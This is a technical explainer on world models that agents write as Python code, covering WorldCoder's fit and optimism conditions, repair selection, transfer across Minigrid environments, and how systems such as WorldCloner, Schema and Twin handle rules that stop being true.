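# Reusing and Editing World Models Written as Code

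## What is a world model written as code, and how does an agent act on it?

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. An agent with a good world model can test plans in the model first and carry out only those that work there. In much of machine learning, the world model is a neural network. A code world model is instead a program, usually in Python, and usually written by a language model that has read a record of what the agent did and what happened next. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, and Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, developed the idea independently at about the same time.

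The language model writes the simulator; it does not make the predictions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for language-model agents, draw the line there. In other designs the language model's own output serves as the prediction, whereas here the language model is only the author of the code that predicts. One gain is speed: Dainese and colleagues found code four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model for each prediction. Another is that a person can open the file, read a rule and change it. (The phrase has a second use. "Code World Model" is also the name of a 32-billion-parameter language model, trained to predict what computer programs do when they run.)

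A code world model consists of a transition function, which maps a state and an action to the next state, and a reward function, which returns the reward for a step and whether the step reaches the goal. WorldCoder, the system of Tang and colleagues, keeps these as separate Python functions so that the goal can change without changing the transition function. Both WorldCoder and the original code world models assume a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. WorldCoder also needs states in symbolic form, as lists of objects with positions and properties rather than pixels.

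### A key, a locked door, a red tile and a goal

This example is a small invented grid in the style of Minigrid, a family of simple grid games that many of these experiments use. The agent starts at A. K is the key, D the locked door, R a red tile and G the goal.

```
#######
#A..#.#
#R..DG#
#K..#.#
#######
```

A transition function for it fits in about fifteen lines:

```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, 1), "down": (0, -1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}

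def transition(state, action):
    s = dict(state)                          # work on a copy
    x, y = s["agent"]
    near_door = abs(x - s["door"][0]) + abs(y - s["door"][1]) == 1
    if action in MOVES:
        target = (x + MOVES[action][0], y + MOVES[action][1])
        blocked = target in s["walls"] or (target == s["door"] and s["locked"])
        if not blocked:
            s["agent"] = target              # the red tile is plain floor
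    elif action == "pickup" and s["agent"] == s["key"]:
        s["key"], s["holding"] = None, True
    elif action == "unlock" and s["holding"] and near_door:
        s["locked"] = False
    return s
```

The reward function is shorter still: it returns 1 and ends the episode when the agent stands on G, and returns 0 otherwise.

A planner is a search procedure that runs the world model to choose actions. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest, calls `transition` on the starting state with each of the six actions, keeps every new state, and repeats this from each of those until the reward function indicates that the goal has been reached. This grid has fewer than thirty states to search. The shortest plan takes nine actions: two moves down across the red tile to the key, pick up, three moves to the door, unlock, and two moves to the goal. Going around the red tile takes eleven. The program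 treats the tile as plain floor, so the planner chooses the shorter route.

All the rules here are in a single function. Another system, PoE-World, instead combines many small programs that each predict one aspect of the next state.

### The same door in PDDL

Some agents keep a second, coarser description of the world beside the Python. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, is a standard notation for actions with preconditions and effects. An operator is an abstract action, such as "open door". Its preconditions and effects consist of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "the door is locked". An operator for the door in the grid could be:

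```
(:action open-door
  :parameters   (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (holding ?k) (locked ?d) (fits ?k ?d))
  :effect       (not (locked ?d)))
```

The question marks stand for any door and any key. The operator doesn't specify coordinates or require the agent to stand next to the door, so it is easy to reuse in another building, but an agent can't use it alone to move around.

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, a system that uses the two notations together. A PDDL planner first produces a sequence of operators, such as "fetch the key, open the door, go to the goal." For each operator, breadth-first search then runs the Python transition function until it finds moves that produce the operator's stated effect. Short Python functions test whether a predicate such as "locked" holds in a given grid state.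 People wrote the operators, and the language model wrote only the transition function.

In its successor, TheoryCoder-2, the language model also writes the operators and the predicate tests. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* that its operators were close to hand-made ones but its predicate tests were brittle. When the state data marked a door as open or closed by changing its name, the language model wrote tests that made false assumptions, such as that an open door vanishes from the state. When each door had true-or-false properties for "closed" and "locked", it wrote correct tests.

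### Acting, recording, comparing, repairing

An agent has to learn the fifteen lines above. Suppose its first program has rules for walls but none for doors. The planner then returns a five-move plan that goes straight through D. The first three moves go as predicted. The program predicts that the fourth will put the agent in the doorway, but the agent stays in front of it.

The agent stores every step, including this failed one, in its replay buffer, the record of its past interactions. In refinement, a language model receives the current code and the stored steps that the code predicts wrongly, and repairs the code. Here the repair adds the second half of the line that defines `blocked`. The planner then runs on the new version, and the cycle repeats.

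Agents differ in how long they follow a plan before making a new one. WorldCoder replans at every step. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the agent commits to a sequence of moves, and a helper program compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops the sequence at the first difference. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stopping rule and lets the language model decide when to revise, plan or experiment.

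Schema's results give an idea of what each step of the loop is worth. Its test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, whose score combines levels completed with the number of actions taken relative to first-time human players. On the 25 public games, Schema with the model Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2%, against 58.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding set-up that could also run code and keep notes. Zeng and colleagues then took parts away, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

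| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check of the program against past records | 62.3% |
| No planner | 59.2% |
| Prose notes in place of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Ten games is a small sample, and the middle three figures are too close to rank, but the largest loss came from letting the agent continue after its model had failed. In one level, the agent assumed that a refuelling station would work twice, continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy. A planner can help even when the program is accurate. In another level, the program had passed all 252 checks, but the agent took 233 actions without a planner, compared with 65 for the complete system.

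### When WorldCoder rewrites its program

WorldCoder turns the decision to repair into two formal conditions. Write $\hat T$ for the program's transition function and $\hat R$ for its reward function. Each record in the replay buffer $D$ holds a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$, the next state $s'$, the goal $c$ in words, and a marker $d$ for whether the episode ended. The fit condition is

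$$\phi_1:\quad \forall (s,a,r,s',c,d)\in D:\quad \hat T(s,a)=s' \ \text{ and }\ \hat R(c)(s,a,s')=(r,d)$$

The fit condition requires the program to reproduce the next state, the reward and whether the episode ended for every interaction in the buffer, so one wrong record is enough to fail. Dainese and colleagues use the same test of correctness, but they also use a graded measure that gives a third of a point for each of the three predictions a program gets right on a record. A program that lacks the door rule and gets one next state wrong in ten records is about 97% accurate by that measure, but it fails the fit condition.

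Fit alone does not get the agent to the goal. Once the program has learned that a locked door blocks the way, but has no rule for unlocking, it may match every record while the planner finds no route to G. Hence the optimism condition. For an episode that starts in state $s_0$ with goal $c$,

$$\phi_2:\quad \exists\, a_1,s_1,\dots,a_\ell,s_\ell:\quad \hat T(s_{i-1},a_i)=s_i \ \text{ for every } i, \ \text{ and }\ \hat R(c)(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)=(r,1) \ \text{ for some } r>0$$

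The program must predict that at least one sequence of actions ends the episode with a positive reward. If it doesn't, the language model has to propose a rule that would make such a sequence possible. It can use general knowledge about keys and doors to choose that rule.

The language model may propose a wrong rule. In a run that Tang and colleagues print in full, the agent had to pick up a box behind a locked door. The language model first proposed that the agent could pick up the key while standing on it. The agent tried this and found that it could not step onto the key. With that failure on record, the language model made a better guess, that the agent could pick up the key from the neighbouring square.

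WorldCoder checks both conditions at every step. If either fails and the buffer holds enough actions (at least 10 by default), the language model rewrites the program until both conditions hold. The agent then usually takes the planner's action, but takes a random one 5% of the time by default. A new goal triggers the same repair process because the old reward function does not cover it, so the optimism condition fails.

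The argument for optimism is that each plan either reaches the goal or produces a counterexample, a step that contradicts the program. Tang and colleagues use this to prove that the agent needs at most $\mathrm{diam}\times(K+1)$ actions to reach the goal. Here $\mathrm{diam}$ is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two states, and $K$ is the size of the largest set of records in which, for each record, some candidate program gets that one wrong and all the others right. The proof assumes a perfect planner, a true set of rules among the candidate programs, and a program that meets both conditions at every step. Taken literally, the bound is infinite in worlds where some states can't be reached from others, such as the grid above, where nothing ever locks the door again.

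A program can meet both conditions and still not be the one a person would have written. For example, the record of the failed move through D fits both the general rule "a locked door blocks the way" and a special case in which moving right from that one square does nothing. Both programs pass, but only the general one is useful in another grid. Rodionov's agent therefore gets repeated prompts to replace special cases with shared rules while still matching every past record.

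### How one environment can differ from another

Researchers classify changes to an environment in several ways. *NovelGym* (2024) lists changes to the layout, the things present, the crafting recipes and the transition dynamics. A change to the transition dynamics means that at least one action in one state now has a different result. *NovGrid* (2022), an extension of Minigrid that changes the rules partway through training, separates changes to objects from changes to how actions work. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes changes to actions as new preconditions or new effects, much as in PDDL.

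For an agent with a program and a replay buffer, five relations are worth keeping apart, because they touch different parts of the code.

| Relation | In the key-and-door grid | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| New layout | The door is in a different wall | None, if the rules read positions from the state |
| New objects | A ball lies in front of the door | The transition function needs rules for balls; the old rules stay true |
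| New goal | "Pick up the key" replaces "reach G" | Only the reward function changes |
| Added rule | The red tile, which the agent has never touched, sends it back to the start | The transition function gains a case that no record contradicts |
| Changed rule | The key that used to open the door no longer does | A rule in the code is now false, and old records support it |

NovelGym's definition of new dynamics covers both added and changed rules. A rule counts as changed rather than added if it contradicts records in the agent's buffer. For example, a rule that sends the agent back to the start when it steps on the red tile is a change if the agent has already crossed that tile without harm. Actual pairs of environments often mix several relations, such as a new object that comes with a new goal.

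### Who edits the program, and in what form

The agent's own language model makes most edits, during the refinement loop described above. It edits the code in response to a list of wrong predictions or an unreachable goal.

A person can also edit the code directly. To keep the agent off the red tile, someone could add `or target == s["red"]` to the line that defines `blocked`. People can also contribute code at the start, as with TheoryCoder's hand-written operators. Tang and colleagues point to another example, RLang, a language people use to give a learning agent part of what they know about its environment.

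In the third kind of edit, a person describes a change in words and a language model turns it into code. WorldCoder does this for goals when it writes a reward function for an instruction such as "open the door". A correction in words leaves more to the language model than a correction in code does. For example, "Keep off the red tile" could become a line in the transition function that treats the tile as a wall, or a line in the reward function that penalizes stepping on it.

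## How does an agent adapt old world-model code to a new environment?

When an agent moves from a room with only walls to a room with a key and a locked door, most of its old program is still correct, including the rules for walls and movement. WorldCoder, the 2024 system in which Tang and colleagues introduced this method, therefore keeps the old program and has a language model repair the parts that fail. This requires almost no change to the algorithm. The agent starts with its old program and replay buffer, and uses the fit and optimism conditions to decide when to rewrite the program, as it does within a single environment.

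### Adding keys and doors to the old program

Suppose the agent from the running example first learned to move in a grid that had only walls and a goal, and then enters the grid with the key and the door. The repaired transition function could differ from the old one like this, with a plus sign before each added line and a minus sign before the line that goes:

```diff
 def transition(state, action):
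     s = dict(state)
     x, y = s["agent"]
+    door = s.get("door")                 # None where there is no door
+    near_door = door and abs(x - door[0]) + abs(y - door[1]) == 1
     if action in MOVES:
         target = (x + MOVES[action][0], y + MOVES[action][1])
-        blocked = target in s["walls"]
+        blocked = target in s["walls"] or (target == door and s["locked"])
         if not blocked:
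             s["agent"] = target
+    elif action == "pickup" and s["agent"] == s.get("key"):
+        s["key"], s["holding"] = None, True
+    elif action == "unlock" and s.get("holding") and near_door:
+        s["locked"] = False
     return s
```

As within a single environment, the failed move at the door leads to the new `blocked` line. Because the program still has no route to the goal, the language model then writes the rules for picking up and unlocking, before the agent has seen either action work. WorldCoder searches in the same order, first for a program that matches every record and then for one that also contains a route to the goal. In pilot runs, Tang and colleagues found that searching for both at once took slightly more calls to the language model.

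The first added line prevents a crash on records from the old grid, which are still in the buffer and contain no door. Without it, the program would stop with an error when it looked up the door's position, and so fail the fit condition. The new program must therefore keep working in the old environment to fit the old records. WorldCoder's own programs need almost no special handling for this, because a state is a list of objects and a search for doors in a room without any returns an empty list.

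Sometimes the old program contains a rule that was too broad from the start. Tang and colleagues print a program in which "toggle", the Minigrid action that opens doors, never does anything. A comment in the code says that the records so far give no reason to assume otherwise. The rule matches every record from a room without doors, but once the agent opens a door, it has to narrow the rule.

### What the language model sees when it repairs a program

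For each repair, the language model receives the current program, one recorded step the program predicts wrongly, and a few steps it predicts correctly (three in the printed examples). The input also includes the wrong prediction, or the error message if the program crashed. The prompt contains questions about which part of the code causes the problem and how to fix it, and a suggestion to shorten the code if it has grown too long.

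The language model returns a complete program, so a repair can break rules that used to work. One of the printed programs has the comment "Existing code for turn left/right here" and a command to do nothing where its rules for turning left and right used to be. The language model had apparently abbreviated its own earlier code. A recorded left turn then contradicted the program and became the failed example in the next repair prompt. The check catches a broken rule only if some record in the buffer exercises that rule.

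### Choosing which version to repair next

Each repair adds a new version of the program and keeps the old one. After a few rounds the system has a tree of versions, some nearly right and some worse than the versions they came from, and has to pick one to repair next. Always picking the version that matches the most records is risky, because further repairs may not improve it.

WorldCoder picks with a rule that Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in full, under the name REx, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. For each version $\rho$, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1:

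$$\theta_\rho \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(1+C\,h(\rho),\;\; 1+C\,(1-h(\rho))+N_\rho\bigr)$$

It then repairs the version with the highest draw. Here $h(\rho)$ is the fraction of the replay buffer that the version reproduces, $N_\rho$ is the number of times the language model has already tried to repair it without reaching a fully correct program, and $C$ sets how much the fraction counts. WorldCoder uses $C=5$. The Beta distribution is a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability, in this case the probability that the next repair succeeds. Its mean is

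$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_\rho]=\frac{1+C\,h(\rho)}{2+C+N_\rho}$$

(The formula printed in the REx paper has $2C$ in place of $C$ in the denominator, which does not follow from the distribution.)

The *REx* project page gives an example with one version that passes 80% of its tests and another that passes 60%. With $C=5$, their means start at 0.71 and 0.57, so the system will usually repair the better version first. The better version's mean drops to 0.63 after one failed repair and to 0.56 after two, just below that of the other version, which is still untried. If one of the failed repairs produced a program that fails every test, that program starts with a mean of 0.14. The system could still repair it next, because it chooses by comparing random draws.

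Tang, Hu and colleagues tested the rule on competition programming, visual puzzles and software verification, where it typically cut the number of language-model calls by a factor of 1.5 to 5. It did not reduce the number of calls on the easiest programming problems. Fixing a single missing door rule is probably closer to those easy problems, and the choice of what to repair should matter more for long programs. Tang and colleagues report that repair could produce world models of more than 150 lines, but only with a good rule for choosing what to repair. They also cap each search at 50 calls, after which the agent continues with the best version so far, even if it still gets some records wrong.

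When the agent moves to a new environment, the formula can still give the old program a high score. Suppose the buffer holds 200 steps from empty rooms, all predicted correctly, and ten steps at a door, all predicted wrongly. The old program then scores about 95%, so it starts as a strong candidate, and a repair that fixes doors but breaks walking scores far lower. But the score measures the share of steps predicted correctly, not how many rules are missing, so a program with no rules for doors scores almost as high as a finished one, although it still fails the fit condition.

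### Five Minigrid environments in a row

The main transfer experiment takes the agent through five Minigrid environments. Each generates random levels, so the layout changes from one episode to the next throughout. Tang and colleagues chose the order so that the steps would need different kinds of change to the program:

| Step | New goal, in words | New dynamics? | New reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|
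| Empty room to DoorKey | "use the key to open the door and get to the goal" | Yes: keys and doors | No |
| DoorKey to Unlock | "open the door" | No | Yes |
| Unlock to Fetch | "fetch a green ball" | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch to UnlockPickup | "pick up the red box" | Yes | No |

The last two columns use the researchers' labels. The final step changes the wording of the goal, but the agent already has a reward function for picking up a named object and has to change it only slightly.

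With the curriculum, the agent solved new environments quickly. When it learned each environment separately, it needed more episodes to collect enough experience for a good program. Tang and colleagues show these results as learning curves over three runs, without a table of numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Transfer and optimism partly substitute for each other. An agent that started from scratch could solve the harder environments only with the optimism condition. Without it, the agent had to find a reward by chance, and random actions are very unlikely to fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network, had the same difficulty. It needed roughly 10,000 to 100,000 steps in most of the environments and did not solve UnlockPickup in 300 million steps. WorldCoder with optimism learned UnlockPickup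 from scratch in at most 100 actions.

Moving from DoorKey to Unlock required optimism even with transfer. The agent already had code for how keys and doors work and needed only a new reward function, so in principle it could succeed on the first attempt, without new experience. To write that function, the language model is given reward functions for earlier goals. For "pick up the yellow box", for instance, it gets those for grey, purple and green boxes. WorldCoder then applies the optimism requirement by checking that the planner can find a way to earn the new reward. Tang and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that prompted GPT-4 for a new reward function and used the output unchecked. To their surprise, the simpler version struggled with the move from DoorKey to Unlock.

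A small mismatch between the two functions can cause such a failure. In one printed run, the language model first had toggling a door change its state to "unlocked", and later corrected the state to "open". A reward function that checked for "unlocked" would never return a reward in a program that writes "open". The planner would find no route, so the optimism condition would fail and both functions would go back for repair before the agent took a step. If the reward function is wrong but the planner can still find a route to a reward, the condition does not catch the error, which shows only when the plan earns no reward.

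These runs used GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the gap between the two versions may well be smaller today, though checking with the planner takes little compute.

### What transfer saves

The run that Tang and colleagues print in full, with the box behind the locked door, took place in UnlockPickup and started from an empty program, so it shows how much an agent has to discover when it has no earlier code to reuse. For comparison with the curriculum, the last column of this table lists the first environment whose goal depends on each rule.

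| What the agent tried | What it learned | First needed in |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | How to turn left and right | Empty room |
| Walking forward, through a locked door | Walking works, but walls and locked doors block it | Empty room; DoorKey for the door |
| Stepping onto the key to pick it up | Objects block the way; pick up from the neighbouring square | DoorKey |
| Toggling the door with the key in hand | The door's state becomes "open" | DoorKey |
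| Picking up the box while holding the key | It must put the key down first | UnlockPickup |

An agent that had completed the first four environments would probably have needed only the last row and the fact that boxes behave like other objects. Tang and colleagues do not show the corresponding run with transfer, so this is an inference from the goals.

The language model's early guesses about the reward improved too. Its first reward function gave a point for each step towards the box and 100 points for picking it up. The next correctly gave one point for holding the box and no points for anything else.

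The final program in this run reaches the goal but has a bug. Before it opens a door, it compares the door's colour with the colour of the object the agent is carrying, so it crashes if the agent is carrying nothing. The agent had evidently never tried a door with empty hands, so no record exposed the bug. An agent that reuses this program inherits the bug, which does no harm until a later environment gives the agent a reason to try a door without a key. The error message then goes into a repair prompt like any other.

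### A known game with an unknown rule

A language model's training data includes a lot of text about keys and doors, and about many games, so the model might write a good program from memory and learn little from the agent's records. This problem applies directly to Sokoban, a 1982 puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, because GPT-4's training data probably includes descriptions of it.

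WorldCoder built a working model of Sokoban from its first 50 actions, and the same code worked on levels with more boxes. The code's rule for pushing looks up whichever box is in front of the player, so extra boxes require no changes. The optimism condition made little difference, because Sokoban gives a point for each box on a target and random play soon earns some. Levels with five or more boxes were too hard, but Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planner. Reinforcement learning with neural networks took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes.

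ReAct, an agent design in which the language model reasons about each move and chooses it directly, also used GPT-4 but solved only 15% of basic Sokoban levels (plus or minus 8 points). Remembering the game was therefore not enough to play it well. The program and the planner help, but GPT-4 could still have written the program from memory. To test this, Tang and colleagues added teleporters, which are not in ordinary Sokoban, and WorldCoder learned this version too. Recall of the standard rules can't explain that result. But GPT-4's training data does include teleporters from other games, so the test shows that it can combine familiar ideas in a new way. A rule unlike anything in that data would be a harder test.

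### Household tasks and leftover code

AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a hot egg in the fridge, needs a longer program to cover containers, appliances and objects that can be hot, cold or clean. There are also many more possible plans, so Tang and colleagues gave the planner a text-matching score that favours partial plans whose description shares words with the goal. WorldCoder wrote most of its AlfWorld program early and made small corrections later, as one would hope, since a mostly correct program should need less and less repair.

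The example program that Tang and colleagues print also shows that repeated repair can leave duplicate and unused code. Three of its functions open a container in exactly the same way. Others, including one that heats an object in a microwave, are complete but never run. The program instead calls a heating function that contains only the comment "Similar implementation as before is assumed". The language model seems to have abbreviated here just as it did with the turning rules. No plan that heats an egg can work in this program, so the program is presumably unfinished. The only part of the method that might remove duplicate or unused functions is the repair prompt's suggestion to shorten long code.

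### Limits of the evidence

Tang and colleagues write that WorldCoder has "only a very basic mechanism for growing and transferring its knowledge". They suggest a library of functions shared across environments and goals as the next step. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), a later paper that uses WorldCoder as a baseline, similarly describes the system as accumulating code without selecting what to keep.

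Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder in only a few environments, all deterministic and symbolic, as it requires. The agent also sees the whole state. *CASSANDRA* (2026) compares WorldCoder with its own system in an environment with chance events, but could use WorldCoder only for the variables that chance does not affect. Tang and colleagues expect that programs with probabilities could remove the need for deterministic environments, and that object detectors could supply the symbolic states, but they tested neither.

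GPT-4 made every change to the programs in the paper's experiments, including those in the appendices. The results therefore show that a language model can adapt an old program, but they don't show what happens when a person changes one. Tang and colleagues argue that people can read and understand knowledge in the form of code, and the printed programs support that claim.

Almost all the changes in these experiments are additions. Keys, doors, balls, boxes and teleporters each add new rules, while the true rules about walls and movement stay the same. Old records can therefore only help, because any program that contradicts them is wrong. None of the experiments tests a changed rule, such as a key that no longer opens its door.

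## What happens when a learned rule stops being true?

Suppose the agent in the running example has opened door D twenty times with its key, and then someone changes the lock. The agent stands on the same square with the same key and tries to unlock the door, but it stays locked. The replay buffer now holds records that disagree:

$$(s,\text{unlock})\to\text{door unlocked}\ \ (\text{20 old records}),\qquad (s,\text{unlock})\to\text{door still locked}\ \ (\text{the new record})$$

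A transition function returns one next state for each state and action, so no program can reproduce both outcomes, and WorldCoder's fit condition can't be met. Tang and colleagues did not test this case, but the algorithm implies that the language model would use up its 50 repair calls and the agent would continue with the best version so far. Because the search favours versions that reproduce more of the buffer, twenty old successes could outweigh the first few failures. The planner would then keep sending the agent to a door it can't open.

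If the new lock is in a different building, the states differ, so the records no longer strictly contradict each other. A program can then make a different mistake by fitting every record with a rule such as "keys work only on doors in column 4", which holds only because of how the two buildings happen to be laid out and fails in the next one.

### Drop the old records, label them, or add a condition

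The simplest answer is to delete the records from before the change. The next repair can then remove the unlocking rule without contradicting any remaining record. But the deleted records also held the evidence for the rules about walls and movement, so a later repair could break those rules unnoticed. The agent would also have to relearn how the old lock worked if it went back.

Labelling keeps both sets of records. Each record carries the name of its environment, and the transition function can read it:

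```python
elif action == "unlock" and s["holding"] and near_door:
    if s["site"] == "old building":
        s["locked"] = False
```

This program predicts correctly in both buildings but has no basis for a prediction in a third. It also needs a person or a detection method to supply the label.

A condition on the state itself can do better. If the state lists colours, the inner test could be `s["key_colour"] == s["lock_colour"]`, which fits the old and new records and also predicts what happens in the third building. This works only if the state includes whatever caused the difference. Two buildings may also be too few to identify the cause. If the old doors were wooden and the new ones are metal, a rule about wood fits the records equally well.

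### Reopening learning after two failures

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system that handled a re-keyed door by overwriting old evidence with new. WorldCloner learns symbolic rules that predict the next state and trains a neural network to choose actions. Each rule has a range of states, an action and an effect. For instance, moving forward might add one to the agent's position anywhere between columns 1 and 5.

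WorldCloner compares each observed step with its rules. If a rule has the right action and effect but its range doesn't include the state, WorldCloner widens the range. If the state is inside the range but the rule predicts the wrong effect, WorldCloner splits the range around that state and writes a new rule for the exception. For example, a general rule for moving forward gets an exception at a wall.

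WorldCloner stops learning once its predictions and behaviour have settled. It starts again when the same rule fails *n* times in a row, or when the same state leads to a wrong prediction on more than *n* visits in a row. Balloch and colleagues set *n* to 2 and give the example of a door that the yellow key used to open and now only the blue one does. The old unlocking rule covers so few states that splitting it leaves nothing, so WorldCloner deletes it and records that the yellow key has no effect. When the agent eventually tries the blue key, WorldCloner adds a new rule. WorldCloner doesn't store past observations, so it never has to reconcile old and new records, but it also can't check whether an update has damaged what it had already learned.

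The experiments used NovGrid and compared WorldCloner with PPO and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural world model. The table gives the number of steps each needed after the change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs:

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
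| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |

WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation, so most of the 980,000 steps probably went into retraining the network that chooses actions. An agent that plans with its program would not need that retraining.

Planning does not ensure that an agent will notice when the lava becomes safe. The old route around the lava still works, so an agent that follows it never sees a wrong prediction. WorldCloner and PPO both took more than 25,000 steps to react at all. Similarly, if the red tile in the running example once sent the agent back to the start but later became harmless, the planner would keep avoiding it without ever making a wrong prediction.

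### New levels and the efficiency score

Several agents from 2026 keep a program through all the levels of an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, whose 25 public games have six to ten levels each. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* that a new level applies the same dynamics to a new layout. The game's rules therefore never change. A learned rule fails because the agent's guess was too broad, or because a later level introduces a mechanism the agent has not seen. Old records stay true, so these games can show whether an agent notices a false rule and protects its correct ones, but not how it responds when a rule really changes, such as when a lock starts working differently.

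The benchmark's score is called relative human action efficiency. For a game with $L$ levels of which the agent completes the first $k$,

$$\text{score}=\frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\ \sum_{l\le k} l\,q_l\right),\qquad q_l=\min\bigl((h_l/a_l)^2,\,1.15\bigr)$$

where $h_l$ is the number of actions a first-time human player needed on level $l$ and $a_l$ is the agent's number. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on every level scores 25%. Level $l$ has weight $l$, so later levels count for more, and missing only the last of six limits the score to 71%. A fast level earns up to 1.15 times its weight and can make up for a slow one, but the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Only actions in the game count, so checking and planning inside the program are free.

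### Checking every repair against the full history

In Schema, the program takes the current screen, the action and an internal state, and returns the predicted next screen and an updated internal state. The internal state lets a rule depend on earlier events that the screen no longer shows. A replay tool runs the program through the recorded actions and reports each mismatch, for instance that 138 of 139 steps were correct and step 139 was wrong. Schema stops a plan at the first wrong prediction, while WorldCloner reacts only after two failures.

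The game AR25 shows how the replay protects older knowledge. The player moves shapes and mirrors until the shapes and their reflections cover a set of targets, and the program has to work out which piece is selected. In a run without the replay tool, the language model revised that part of the code on level 3, where a target hid the selection marker. The revision helped on level 3, but the program then reproduced only one of 16 recorded steps from level 1, after previously reproducing all 16. Agreement with the whole history fell from 97.7% (42 of 43 steps) to 65.2% (30 of 46). With the tool, Schema's final program for this game reproduced 267 of 268 steps.

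This kind of damage helps explain why Schema's score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 62.3% without the history check. The drop to 58.8% when prose notes replaced the program has a different cause. On one level that required fitting together shape-changing pieces, the agent with prose notes kept revisiting the connection rules and took 1,219 actions, while the complete system listed the possible arrangements in code and took 279. Across all 25 games and four model configurations, Schema scored between 86.1% and 99.2%, compared with 45.4% to 62.3% for the same models in ordinary coding set-ups.

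Sometimes a contradicted rule needs to be replaced rather than given another condition. In a text game where the player has to work out which strings a hidden rule accepts, Schema's first rule was that accepted strings end in "a". When the game rejected "ba", the language model added the condition that they also start with "a". The narrower rule fit the records until the game accepted "ac". The language model then replaced both conditions with a new rule, that the string contains more a's than b's, which was correct on all eight quiz questions.

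Other systems use weaker versions of the history check. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accepts a repair only if it lowers the total error on recorded episodes held out when the program was written. This guards against repairs that work only on the examples used to write them. But a repair can break one old prediction and still pass if it fixes enough others.

### Reusing a rule 25,000 actions later

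MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect, tests whether a rule survives a long period of learning. At action 2,629, the player slid across ice until a wall stopped it. Schema wrote a sliding rule and tested it nine more times. Its program then matched all 2,638 steps so far.

Almost 25,000 actions later, the agent entered another room with an ice maze. By then the system had shortened the language model's conversation history at least 35 times, so the model could not rely on it for information about the first room. The language model added only the new room's layout and left the program's 58 main functions and classes unchanged. The planner found a 38-action route to the gem, and every step went as predicted.

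Zeng and colleagues compared this run with one by the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. After 20,673 actions, Schema had 30 gems and Codex had 23. After about 20,000 actions, Schema's program was 2,012 lines long, while a version of Schema that used prose had 6,133 lines of notes. These are single runs, and the ice behaved the same way throughout. They show that a growing program can preserve a correct rule, which is a different task from revising a rule that has become false.

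### No move until the program fits

Schema's language model decides when to run the history check. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) requires the check. The software around the language model sends no action to the game until the program reproduces every recorded step. It then compares each new screen with the prediction and stops at the first difference.

When predictions fail, Twin groups the errors by action and by the colour of the affected object. If the same action has different effects on the same kind of object, Twin prompts the language model to split the rule by adding a condition on some feature of the earlier state. After the repairs, 31 situations that a program had once predicted wrongly came up again, and it predicted all 31 correctly.

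New levels still exposed rules that were too specific. In a game about colouring tiles, the first test for winning described one finished board. When the next level loaded, the test reported a win on a board the agent had not yet solved. The language model rewrote the test to require that every tile have the colour its clue calls for. In many games, prediction accuracy dropped at the start of a level and recovered after repairs.

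Matching the past was no guarantee of having the right rule. Skoutnev and colleagues took the final programs and tested them on actions the agent had never tried, from states it had visited:

| Test | Screens predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 99.4% |
| Untried actions in visited states | 70.1% |
| Probes across levels or games | 16.3% |

In one game, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded steps but only 9.9% of untried ones. The last row is based on 98 probes and combines moves between levels with moves between games, so it is weak evidence about either.

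If a lock really changed, Twin's compulsory check could leave the agent unable to move. Twin's transition function normally reads a single screen, so no program would fit two identical screens with different outcomes. A program could get around this by counting its own calls, as one of Twin's programs did, and treating everything after a certain call as a new period. Schema's internal state would allow the same thing explicitly. Either way, the program would be labelling records by time and would not explain why the lock changed. None of the ARC-AGI-3 studies tests this, because the games don't change their rules.

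### Does the agent need a program at all?

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, repeated simplification and a replay check, and scored 58.1% with GPT-5.5. Because that result could not show which part mattered, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions. The first was required only to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, and the third was regularly prompted to simplify it. The fourth added a fixed structure for the code and tools that replay every attempt from level 1 onwards. All four could write and run code at any time.

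| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
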